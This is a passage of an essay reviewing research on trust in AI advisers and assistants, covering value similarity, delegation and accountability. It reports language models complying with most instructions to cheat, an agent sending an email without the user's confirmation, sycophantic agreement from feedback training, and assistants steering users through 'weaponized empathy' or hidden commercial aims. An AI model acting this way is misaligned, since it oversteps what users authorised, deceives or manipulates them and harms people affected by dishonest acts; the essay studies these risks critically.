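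At least three explanations fit such a correlation. Participants may have trusted an agent because it seemed to share their values. They may have trusted it for some other reason and then assumed that it shared their values. Or they may have liked its advice and rated it highly on everything. The researchers asked participants to choose one agent to take into the building and explain why, and 55 gave a reason. About 42% of the reasons concerned common values, but 23% concerned balanced advice, which an agent could give whatever its user valued. If the design had worked, it would at least have ruled out the second explanation, because participants' trust could not have influenced which values the researchers gave an agent.

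Among participants who felt closer to the second agent than the first, the first had often promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, while the second had often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the second agent's values were more relevant to a rescue. This fits the theory of salient values well, since the questionnaire measures what matters to people in general rather than in a rescue. They also suspect that some participants saw values in the advice that the researchers had not intended, which is plausible because the researchers themselves needed three rounds of revision to settle the wording.

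### Machines that take the user's side

A simpler way to control similarity is to have the machine argue for or against a position. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Eder, Lechner and Jakesch asked 1,000 people in the UK for their views on one of five subjects, such as higher taxes for the rich or animals in research. Participants then discussed the subject for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which the researchers had told to argue a randomly chosen side and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

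Participants trusted the model more when it took their side. Trust rose by about 0.22 standard deviations for each standard deviation the model's position was closer to theirs. The model's side was assigned at random, so trust cannot have caused the agreement in this experiment. The effect is modest, but it came from a conversation of a few minutes about a subject the participants had not chosen.

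Sharing a personality with the model did not have the same effect. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going.

Participants also rated the software as more competent, by 0.19 standard deviations, when it argued for the view they already held, even though the same software argued both sides. The 2003 model would not predict this, because it bases confidence on performance. A participant might defend the higher rating by saying that software that reaches the right conclusion is probably competent, but her only evidence that the conclusion is right may be that she already believed it.

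*Artificial Ideologies*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports a similar result for objectivity. It compared neutral assistants with ones that shared a user's views on politics, race or gender. The 483 participants rated the assistants that agreed with them as more objective, and this perceived objectivity statistically accounted for their greater willingness to let those assistants make decisions. The experiment did not vary perceived objectivity independently, so it is weaker evidence that the perception caused the willingness. Still, people apparently do not see an assistant that agrees with them as biased in their favour.

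These results matter commercially because developers can easily make models agree with users. Eder and colleagues cite research finding that training on human feedback encourages models to agree with users even when they are wrong. A company could therefore gain trust by making its model more agreeable, even if that made it less accurate.

However, people with different values can hold the same opinion. One person may oppose spending on space exploration because the money could feed the hungry, and another because she resents paying taxes. A model that argued against the spending would share both people's opinion but the values of at most one.

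### Robots that learn what a person values

A system that shares a user's values should also act on them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) tested this with a computer game in which participants searched a town for gunmen. At each site, an AI adviser recommended whether to send an armoured robot in first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but participants who met a gunman without it lost five points of health. People differ in how much time they will spend to avoid an injury, and Bhat and Shi used this trade-off to represent participants' values.

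The adviser estimated the trade-off from each person's choices. Let *w* be the weight that the person puts on health, and 1 − *w* the weight on time. The adviser begins with a belief *b*(*w*) about which weights are likely, and after each choice it updates this belief:

new *b*(*w*) ∝ P(choice | *w*) × *b*(*w*).

Weights that would have made the choice more likely gain credibility. In the model, a person accepts a recommendation with probability

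*t* + (1 − *t*)*p*,

where *t* is their trust in the adviser, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability that they would choose the same action anyway. Only *p* depends on their values. If *t* is 1, they accept every recommendation whatever their values are, and the adviser learns nothing from them. A professor who approved every draft because she trusted her assistant completely would leave it just as ignorant.

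The researchers compared three advisers. One assumed that everyone shared its own trade-off, one learned the person's trade-off but kept basing its recommendations on its own, and one adopted the trade-off it had learned. Fifty-four people took part across two experiments. When the adviser started with a good estimate based on earlier players, adapting to the individual did not seem to increase trust. When the adviser started with no information, participants trusted the adaptive version more, thought it performed better and were more inclined to rely on it, although the team's measured performance was no better.

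These results are tentative because there were so few participants, and the absence of a benefit in the first experiment is especially uncertain. They suggest that a good default can provide much of the benefit of personalisation when people's values do not differ much. The experiments changed actual value alignment, because they changed the adviser's recommendations and not just its description. But participants may have noticed only that the advice suited them, and not that the adviser shared their values.

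A companion study, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), used simulated people to examine when a mismatch in values matters. A mismatch reduced trust when threats were common but made little difference when they were rare. In one simulated case, a perfect match did not help. Suppose the person and the adviser both put a weight of 0.9 on health and 0.1 on time, and that an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 before weighting. Sending in the robot then carries a penalty of 10 × 0.1 = 1, while meeting a gunman without it carries a penalty of 10 × 0.9 = 9. If 30% of sites contain a gunman, the average penalty for going in without the robot is 2.7, so both would send it every time.

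At seven sites in ten, however, nobody is there, and going straight in would have been safe. The simulated people judge each recommendation by how it turned out, so at these sites they lose trust in the adviser even when it recommends what they would have chosen themselves. Bhat and colleagues built this rule into the simulation, and real people may be more forgiving. But the example shows how a user could mistake bad luck or sensible caution for a difference in values.

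### Whether similarity matters less with a machine

Similar values might affect people differently when they know the other party is a machine. Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, presented some participants with two AI advisers and others with two human ones. One adviser in each pair had values closer to the participant's. The researchers measured how much more willing participants were to seek and follow that adviser's advice on imaginary problems in finance, healthcare and personnel.

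In a first experiment with 145 young adults, participants preferred the more similar adviser, about equally strongly for AI and for humans. A second experiment with 116 people used charts that compared each participant's answers on Schwartz's questionnaire with the advisers' values, and separated problems that depended on facts from those that depended on values. The preference for the similar adviser was again about as strong for AI as for humans on factual problems, but it was weaker for AI on value problems.

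Li and Xu suggest that people treat an AI much like a person without thinking about it when a question is factual, but that a question about values prompts them to reflect that an AI has none. They worry that users may therefore be least alert to an AI's values when those values matter most. This is possible, but participants might also have reasoned, sensibly, that the charts revealed little about how an AI would advise them. The evidence for the difference was clear for following advice but borderline for seeking it.

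Similarity mattered about as much for factual problems as for value problems. This is perhaps more surprising, because someone's commitment to tradition is weak evidence of how well they can assess an investment. However, the advisers differed only in their values, so participants had almost no other basis for choosing between them. The preference would probably shrink if participants also knew how often each adviser was right.

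Myers and Everett compared trust in human and AI moral advisers in four earlier studies with 2,604 participants. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, participants trusted AI advisers less even when they gave the same advice as humans. Participants also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it aimed at the greatest overall welfare. Such advice may involve accepting harm to a few people to benefit many, or putting a larger number of strangers before one's own family. Participants expected AI to be more utilitarian than people, so they may trust an AI adviser less even before it gives any advice.

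Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree more with the AI in future than with a human. They were wise not to take agreement about one case as proof of shared values.

This caution can be reconciled with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which people overestimated how similar a chatbot's economic choices would be to their own. A person can overestimate how often an AI will agree with her and still expect more agreement from a human. People may also project their values less readily when the question is openly moral.

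### Accepting a verdict

Trusting an adviser and acting on its advice can depend on different things. In experiments reported in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025), participants read about an AI system that looks for suspicious patterns in the decisions of judges and bank staff. In some versions, the system reported findings that would appeal to liberals, such as a loan manager rejecting unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In others, the findings would appeal to conservatives, such as a judge ruling against polluting companies unusually often.

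*A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions* (Liu and Moore, 2022), an earlier report on the first two experiments, found that participants were more willing to have the person investigated when the verdict suited their politics, but did not trust the AI more or think it fairer. The 2025 article reanalysed these experiments and found some effect on trust and fairness in one of them. Its analysis assumed from the start that a match would probably have a positive effect, which can influence the result when the evidence is weak.

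A third experiment measured 302 people's support for LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection instead of relying on their general politics. Its measure of willingness to act was also more demanding, because participants had to say whether the judge or loan manager should be suspended during the investigation. The table's middle columns show how much the gap between responses to liberal and conservative verdicts widened with each standard deviation of support for the cause. The last column shows how much each response rose with a more favourable view of AI's usefulness. All figures are in standard deviations.

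| Response | Match on LGBTQ+ rights | Match on the environment | Favourable view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act on the verdict | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Trust in the AI's judgement | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Fairness of using AI for this | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Fairness of the AI's recommendation | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24–0.25 |

Trust depended more on what participants thought of AI in general, and willingness to act depended more on whether the verdict suited them. The effect of a match in values on trust was barely distinguishable from zero for LGBTQ+ rights and indistinguishable from zero for the environment.

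Willingness to act may be a response to the discrimination rather than to the AI. Someone who cares deeply about discrimination against same-sex couples will want a biased loan manager suspended whoever discovers the bias, and none of the experiments included a human investigator for comparison. Such a person may also have reason to think that this kind of bias is common, and so find the verdict more believable. Liu and Moore note that these effects need not be irrational. Their samples also leaned left. In the third experiment, 59% of participants placed themselves left of centre and 14% right of it, so the results provide little evidence about conservatives.

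### Telling people that an AI has values

If shared values increase trust, describing an AI's values to users should make some of them rely on it more and others less. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues hoped that showing users an AI's values would make them warier of its suggestions and less reliant on it (*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 2026). Earlier research had found that people in India and the United States accept many of the suggestions AI writing tools offer, and that these suggestions make Indian writers' work more Western and less distinctive.

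The researchers recruited 73 people in India and 76 in the United States to write two short pieces, such as one about a favourite food or a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. As participants typed, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time in grey text, which they could accept by pressing a key. The researchers measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished piece that came from the AI. Unlike most of the other studies, which used ratings, this experiment measured behaviour, but it did not measure trust.

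To describe the AI's values, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, at least ten times each, and put the results in bar charts. One chart showed how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion supposedly were in its life. The researchers used the charts to present the AI as having values, and do not claim that the charts captured what it really values. Most of its writing suggestions were neutral on the values shown.

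| Group | Before writing | Pieces with specific personal material | Average similarity between pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts | Answered a survey about their own values | 38.8% | 0.531 |
| Charts only | Saw the AI's values | 60.3% | 0.462 |
| Survey, then charts | Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values | 39.6% | 0.581 |
| Survey, then comparison | Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values beside their own | 29.1% | 0.596 |

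On average, the groups that saw charts relied on the AI 20% less than the group that did not. But only the group that saw charts without first answering the survey differed significantly from the group without charts. The AI supplied 23.8% of its text, compared with 36.4% for the group without charts. It also wrote the most distinctive pieces. One participant described a cornbread recipe that most women in a small town would have done anything to get. The reduction appeared in both countries, although Indian participants relied on the AI much more overall (44.0% of their text, against 17.7% for Americans).

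Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison to work best, because it showed people how the AI differed from them. They suggest several reasons why it did not. Seeing the AI's answers beside their own may have led participants to think of it as a person, and so to trust it more. The comparison may have reduced their values to a few bars that seemed too crude to take seriously, or it may have had no obvious connection with writing about food. The plain charts, by contrast, may have made participants question their assumptions about what the AI could do. They may have realised that it could not write about their lives with any subtlety, and put in more of their own words.

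None of these explanations has been tested, and the order of the tasks may explain the result instead. The group that saw only the charts was the only one that had not answered 15 questions about values before writing. They may have written more themselves because they were fresher, or because the survey had not primed them to make general statements about family and religion. The fairest test of the charts compares the group that saw no charts with the group that answered the survey and then saw the same charts. In that comparison, the reduction in reliance was not significant. The statistical test also treated each participant's two pieces as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

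Among participants who saw charts, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, as the theory of salient value similarity predicts. Differences over social values had the strongest association with reliance. However, the analysis did not account for participants' countries, and Indians and Americans may have differed in both their values and their habits with AI. It also left out the group without charts. If the same pattern appeared in that group, the charts could not be the cause.

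### Ratings, choices and reliance

Similarity most reliably affects how people rate a system. They rate it as more trustworthy, competent and objective when it takes their side. Agreement with its political verdict has a smaller and less consistent effect on trust, and a similar personality does not increase trust.

People also tend to favour similarity when choosing between advisers or deciding whether to support an investigation. In Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment, over 72% of participants chose the agent they had ranked highest on similarity and trust. But no real hostages were at risk in that experiment, and the patients and investments in Li and Xu's study were also imaginary.

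There is less evidence about reliance. Bhat and Shi found that people agreed more often with an adviser that had adopted their trade-off, but such an adviser recommends what they would have done anyway, so agreement would rise even if they ignored it. Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used, but did not vary how closely the AI's values matched theirs.

Participants in Eder and colleagues' experiment thought the model more persuasive when it agreed with them, yet they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this larger change may be a statistical effect, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which would look like persuasion by an opponent. In a second study in *Artificial Ideologies*, 636 people voted on an imaginary planning measure after an AI argued against their views. Its recommendation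 seemed to sway liberals but not conservatives. Users' ratings of a system are therefore a poor guide to how much it has influenced them, and they may be least cautious with a system that has told them only what they already thought.

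## Letting a system act on one's values

People tend to rate a system more highly when it seems to share their values, but they risk nothing by rating it. The professor risks more when she lets her assistant answer students in her name. To answer well, the assistant would first have to learn her values, and few people would fill in a long questionnaire before using a mail program. The assistant might instead learn her values from what she tells it day to day.

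### Learning a person's values from conversation

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well an AI can do this and how people judge the result. In this study, the chatbot Day inferred people's values. The researchers recruited 20 people in their twenties through their own networks. Over several weeks, each participant had about eight conversations with Day and sent it around 160 messages. The researchers instructed the language model behind Day to talk like a good friend and did not mention values, so people chatted about work, food, games and their worries. The participants also answered a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 narrower values.

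A long interview then tested whether the AI could extract, embody and explain participants' values. For extraction, participants explored a map of the topics the AI had found in their chats, with the evidence for each. Eighteen of the 20 agreed the map was accurate, although one pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI would only get an impression of her at work.

For embodiment, the AI answered five questions, such as what the wealthy owe to society, as if it were the participant. Participants rated each answer from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing its source. On questions they had written themselves, answers drawn from their chats averaged 4.83, and answers drawn from their survey scores averaged 4.62. Answers meant to be the opposite of what they would say averaged 2.27. But answers that expressed randomly chosen values averaged 3.70, slightly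 above the middle of the scale, and some participants explained that these were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone. An assistant could therefore seem to share a user's values to some extent by being agreeable and vague.

Finally, the AI predicted each participant's answers to the 57 questions and explained them in the first person. It gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people picking numbers from one to six at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The chats therefore contained information about people's values, but not enough to predict a particular answer reliably.

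Some of the AI's reasoning was poor. It concluded that one participant cared little about being wealthy partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. Another participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI gave him a 2, explaining that this was "not really something I think about", although the subject had never come up. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

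He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. We can't tell which from his reaction. Yun and colleagues therefore treat all such reactions only as evidence of perceived value alignment, and warn that the "rhetorical force" of an explanation can sway people whether or not the system has understood them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check a system before relying on it, because reading its explanations is one of the few checks an ordinary user can make.

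By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values, and seven believed that it can have them. Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its understanding of a person's values to steer that person. An assistant that correctly described how much the professor cared about her students could still use that knowledge against her interests, for example by presenting an expensive upgrade as a way of helping them.

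### Advisers that match a decision, its reasons or both

A correct profile of someone's values doesn't settle whether a system should recommend what the person would decide or argue from what they care about, which may lead to a different decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated these two approaches in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. Each dilemma set two of Schwartz's values against each other.

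In one dilemma, the user's best friend Maya is anxious about her thirtieth birthday party, which she has planned for months. The user is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday. Should she go to the party, or stay at home and prepare? The researchers treated going as the choice that benevolence favours and staying at home as the choice that achievement favours. A participant who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement saw these three replies, shortened here:

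| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | Go to the party | Maya has told you how vulnerable she feels, and a close friend should be there |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Managing a demanding schedule with composure builds a reputation as a competent person |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for Maya means not turning up too drained to be warm, and giving her proper attention when you can |

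For a participant who scored higher on achievement, the researchers assumed that staying at home was the right decision. The reasons-only adviser therefore gave her the argument about composure and reputation, which appealed to her stronger value but supported going. Each adviser had a colour and kept the same relation to the participant's values throughout, so that people could get to know it.

After each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to consult on a similar decision of their own. They chose the reasons-only adviser 40% of the time, the full match 31% and the decision-only adviser 29%. This is surprising because people in other experiments favoured systems that agreed with them. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that starts from what they care about but offers an alternative, as a good friend might when playing devil's advocate.

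However, the researchers inferred each participant's "decision" from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Someone who values her friends above her career may still stay at home before a big presentation, and the adviser labelled "reasons only" would then agree with both her reasons and her decision. Participants' most common reason for liking an adviser best overall was that it matched their own thinking, values or choices. This reason appeared in 31 of the 95 explanations analysed, including ten from people who preferred the reasons-only adviser.

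The participants' values also gave the reasons-only adviser an advantage. Of the 121 participants, 107 ranked concern for others above power and achievement. In half of the dilemmas, the adviser therefore usually recommended the self-interested option on unselfish grounds. It told people to stay at home for Maya's sake, or to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics to improve it from within. Many people would be glad to hear this, and participants' preference for the reasons-only adviser was stronger in these dilemmas than in the others.

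Participants may also have paid less attention to the reasons than the design required. Before the experiment, other readers had identified the intended value in 94% of single replies. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same thing for different reasons, they rated the difference at only 3.02 out of 5. This could explain why the full-match and decision-only advisers, which differed only in their reasons, were about equally popular.

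### From asking for advice to handing over a task

Park and colleagues next asked participants to imagine using the same advisers for new tasks. The tasks included handling a disagreement with someone close, replying to a hostile comment, apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities, choosing which job applicants to take forward and removing posts from a forum. For each task, participants said which adviser they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and could write back themselves or let an adviser draft a reply for them to edit. They could always refuse all three advisers.

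Participants had earlier chosen the reasons-only adviser more often than the full match, by 8.3 percentage points. On the new tasks, the gap shifted by 12.9 points towards the full match, though it did not end up clearly ahead. A natural explanation is that people who hand over a task have to live with the decision, while people who are only listening can enjoy a good argument for the other side and then ignore it.

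The change of tasks may also explain some of the shift. Participants did not see what any adviser would say about the new tasks, so they had to rely on their earlier impressions. The instructions offered them a reminder of what each adviser had decided, which may have drawn their attention to decisions and away from reasons.

The clearer result is that people refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about acting. The drafting figure is harder to compare because it comes from different situations. But consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the 26-point rise between them must come from what the adviser would be allowed to do.

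When participants did let an adviser act, they chose the three advisers about equally often. Whether an adviser matched their measured values had no detectable effect on this choice, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. In an exploratory analysis, the third of participants with the most sharply ranked values turned down 41% of offers to draft a reply, compared with 16% for the third with the least sharply ranked values. A match should matter most to people with sharply ranked values, but they may also be the ones who most want to choose their own words.

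Nobody told participants which adviser matched their values, so the experiment cannot show that they would refuse a system they knew shared their values. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may delegate more readily when they actually have 300 emails to answer. Still, participants often preferred to act for themselves, even after seeing an adviser argue from their own values eight times.

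### Regretting a good email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The documents were invented and the email account was only for testing. After seeing what the agent did in each task, students rated it on five-point scales.

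| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing materials | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

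All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent went further than the user would have authorised, even if it did the job well. In a milder case involving the schedule, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had also saved a file on the computer.

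One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". A signed delegation would not resolve this objection, because people often discover what they want to say only when they read a draft. The professor would also have discovered what she wanted to say if she had seen the refusal before it went out.

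The assignment task involved higher stakes than the email, since a student who submitted the wrong file could lose marks. But the agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting it. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone do not make people withdraw trust, and that it probably matters more whether an action reaches someone else and cannot be undone.

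This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in several other ways. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some of the fall in trust may be ordinary disappointment with the writing. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent messages without showing them first. If it had shown them, the students might have had little to regret. They strongly agreed that they would use an agent in future if it had the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5), so they were not hostile to agents in general.

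The study helps explain why shared values may not be enough, although it did not measure values. If the assistant's priorities closely matched the professor's, she would need to correct fewer letters. She still would not know in advance which ones needed correcting, and she could not take back a letter that had already reached a student.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

The danger discussed so far is that a system does something its user would not have wanted. People may also use a system to do things they want done but would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. The actual rolls were worth 35 cents, while always reporting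 a six would have earned 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The share of honest participants was almost the same in both studies.

| Method | What participants had to do | Approximate share who were honest |
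|---|---|---|
| Reporting themselves | Enter each result | 95% |
| Exact rules | Say which number the program should report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Example data | Choose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from | 50% |
| General goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Someone who gives a program exact rules has to write down the lie, for instance by telling it to report a six whenever it sees a one. Turning a dial towards profit can get the same result without the person stating how. Köbis and colleagues argue that this gives people plausible deniability, which makes cheating morally easier, partly because they can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that people can therefore pass on an intention to cheat while feeling less responsible for the cheating.

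The figures fit this explanation, but they do not show what people felt. The researchers asked participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern in the answers. Vagueness also cannot explain all of the dishonesty, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even among people who had to spell out the rules. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps it is easier to write a dishonest rule once than to lie about each roll.

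The dial may also exaggerate the difference. It had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest. A participant who chose a setting near that end might have seen it as a compromise rather than a lie. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls and when they changed the labels on the dial.

These results make it harder to say what it would mean for a person's values to carry over. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the groups in the first study should have had much the same values. Yet a system that learned from how people reported their own rolls would infer that nearly everyone puts honesty above a few cents, while one that learned from how they set the dial would infer that most people don't. If the professor sets her assistant the goal of keeping her inbox clear, it may refuse students she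 would never have refused if she had written the replies herself, and its log will record only that she wanted a clear inbox.

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write such instructions, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, a share similar to that among people who set exact rules. They did not clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, participants intended machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9% compared with 85.0%).

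The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing could cost them money. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% of them in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-rolling one. A blunt prohibition at the end of the user's message reduced compliance most, though a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. Newer models may behave differently. But the comparison shows that perfect obedience has a drawback, because it doesn't prompt people to reconsider their instructions. A secretary who was uneasy about refusing a student might say so, and the professor would then have to decide whether she meant the instruction.

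After trying the task themselves and instructing both kinds of agent, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated said so too.

*Don't blame me* (2026) provides more direct evidence on feelings of responsibility. Its participants supervised a system and chose actions to keep drones from crashing. They felt less responsible when the system gave them only one action than when it gave them two, four or six. The study concerns oversight rather than delegation, but it suggests that people feel less responsible when a system narrows their choices. The professor had a wide range of choices when she set up her assistant, so she might not feel less responsible in this way.

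Other people may not excuse her in any case. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a morally bad outcome, observers held a person more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if they had worked with another human. If the same applies to delegation, the student could blame the professor more for leaving the letter to software than for leaving it to a secretary.

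## Whether both conditions are needed, and what follows for oversight

If the student blames her professor, she at least has somebody to complain to, but that doesn't improve the assistant's judgement. A system can have somebody who answers for it, share the user's values, do both, or do neither. Suppose the same student writes to four versions of the assistant, one for each case.

| Does somebody answer for it? | Does it weigh emergencies as the professor would? | What happens | What trust is warranted |
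|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The student gets her extension, and the university would correct a mistake | The professor can leave the assistant in charge of the kinds of request that someone has tested. She and the student can trust the university |
| Yes | No | The assistant refuses, and the board overturns the refusal | Both can trust the university to put mistakes right, but the professor should approve the assistant's letters herself |
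| No | Yes | The student gets her extension, but nobody knows who maintains the assistant | The professor can rely on the assistant for now, but neither she nor the student has anyone to trust |
| No | No | The assistant refuses, and nobody will look into it | None. The professor should switch it off |

The table assumes that the university is honest and takes appeals seriously, which a name at the bottom of a letter does not guarantee.

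The hardest case is an assistant that has the right priorities but nobody accountable for it. Simion and Kelp could call it trustworthy, while Ryan would say there is nobody to trust. Either way, the professor knows the assistant only from the letters she has seen, and its software can change. Loi, Gießler and colleagues (2019), in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, ask whether retraining a model makes it a different system, and whether users should then reconsider their trust. If nobody has to tell the professor about an update, she may learn of it from a bad letter. An assistant can therefore deserve her reliance without anyone being accountable for it, but she will seldom have good reason to keep relying on it.

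The assistant does not need to share the professor's values for much of its work, such as booking rooms. Shared values are also not enough for trust, even with accountability. An assistant could share the professor's priorities and still send the extension to the wrong student. If she were prejudiced against some of her students, an assistant that shared her values would show the same prejudice in every letter it wrote. Her students would then have no good reason to trust it, even if she did.

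### When compensation can replace shared values

Because the theatre promised to replace lost coats, nobody needed to ask what the robots valued. A similar promise would cover some of the assistant's mistakes. If it booked the professor on the wrong train, a new ticket would leave her about as well off as before.

This works when the person harmed notices the harm, has a claim against somebody, and can get back roughly what she lost. All three may be false for the student. She may believe that the professor wrote the refusal. The vendor's contract is with the university, so she may have no claim against the vendor, and no payment gives back a year of study. If the board overturns the refusal within a week, she has lost little, but if she has already left the university, the harm may be permanent. A company may also find it cheaper to pay for harm than to prevent it.

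When nobody can reverse the harm, the protection has to come before the act. Shared priorities would provide some protection, and so would a rule that the assistant may draft refusals but not send them. Many participants in Park and colleagues' experiment seem to have wanted a similar limit, since they would consult an adviser but not let it act. The rule is much easier to verify than the priorities, but it requires somebody to read the refusals properly, which the secretary with 300 letters a day cannot do.

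### Evidence for users

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) add competence to the conditions. They consider an assistant trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its user's values and interests. In their view, this requires developers who can build a capable assistant and who have the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

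They include the developers because a user can misjudge an assistant without ever seeing it fail. In their example, someone treats her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but its developers designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access to her. She might enjoy every trip, but the developers know what the assistant optimises for and she doesn't.

Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from three sources. At the design level, developers should test the assistant and study how people come to misjudge it. As organisations, they should set up internal review, publish documentation and monitor the assistant after release. Outside bodies should audit them, hold them to account and give users a way to seek redress. Internal measures are not enough, because a company's commercial aims may conflict with its users' interests, and a company can gain a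 good reputation by signing an ethical commitment yet suffer little for breaking it.

The more evidence a user has, the less she needs to trust. Manzini and colleagues argue that where people cannot judge the other party's motives, and especially where interests may conflict, assurances and guarantees should replace trust. They add that even good documentation can only signal trustworthiness, not prove it, because nobody can remove all uncertainty about such complex AI systems.

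The requirement about motives seems too strong. A vendor that cares only about clearing inboxes might still produce an assistant that treats the student well, by luck or because the law requires it. The vendor's motives matter more later, when an update could make the assistant more profitable and less considerate. The professor therefore has reason to ask about them as evidence about future versions, but not as a separate condition for trusting the present one.

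### Institutions for everyone else

The student cannot weigh any of this evidence, because she did not choose the assistant and may not know that it exists. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that most of the public, like her, are subject to AI more than they use it. People encounter too many systems, often unknowingly, to assess each one, and they cannot discourage bad systems by refusing to buy them.

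People already cope with this problem elsewhere. Patients trust that medicine has rules and that somebody enforces them, so they don't investigate every doctor. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards look for institutions with norms upheld by visible sanctions, officials with the power to enforce those norms, and shared signs that let people recognise good conduct. They think the public distrusts AI because these are missing, not because people don't understand how it works.

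Knowles and Richards conclude that documentation should be for expert auditors, who would also need something like case law, a record of past decisions about which systems were acceptable and why. Explaining a system's inner workings to the public would not directly build trust and might even erode it, by suggesting that people must judge the technology for themselves. Knowles and Richards still want people to be able to challenge a system, including in court.

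Their argument is theoretical, and one of its practical recommendations could backfire. They advise institutions to publicise the removal of harmful AI as proof that enforcement works, but news of problems can lower trust, as it did in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment. They also explain trust by what people see of an institution, so a convincing appearance of enforcement might win as much trust as actual enforcement.

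Loi and colleagues, writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and a group of Swiss researchers, offer a partial safeguard. They argue that the majority's trust is well placed only if a more competent and sceptical minority can check whether that trust is deserved. Companies should therefore release even information that ordinary users cannot understand, and consumer groups and trade unions should learn to use it. The law should also protect whistleblowers, since outsiders may have no other way to learn of violations inside a company.

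The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the professor and the student have different relationships to the assistant. The professor decides what it may do, so she needs to know which requests somebody has tested it on. The student needs an institution that works whether or not she understands it.

### The objection to "trustworthy AI"

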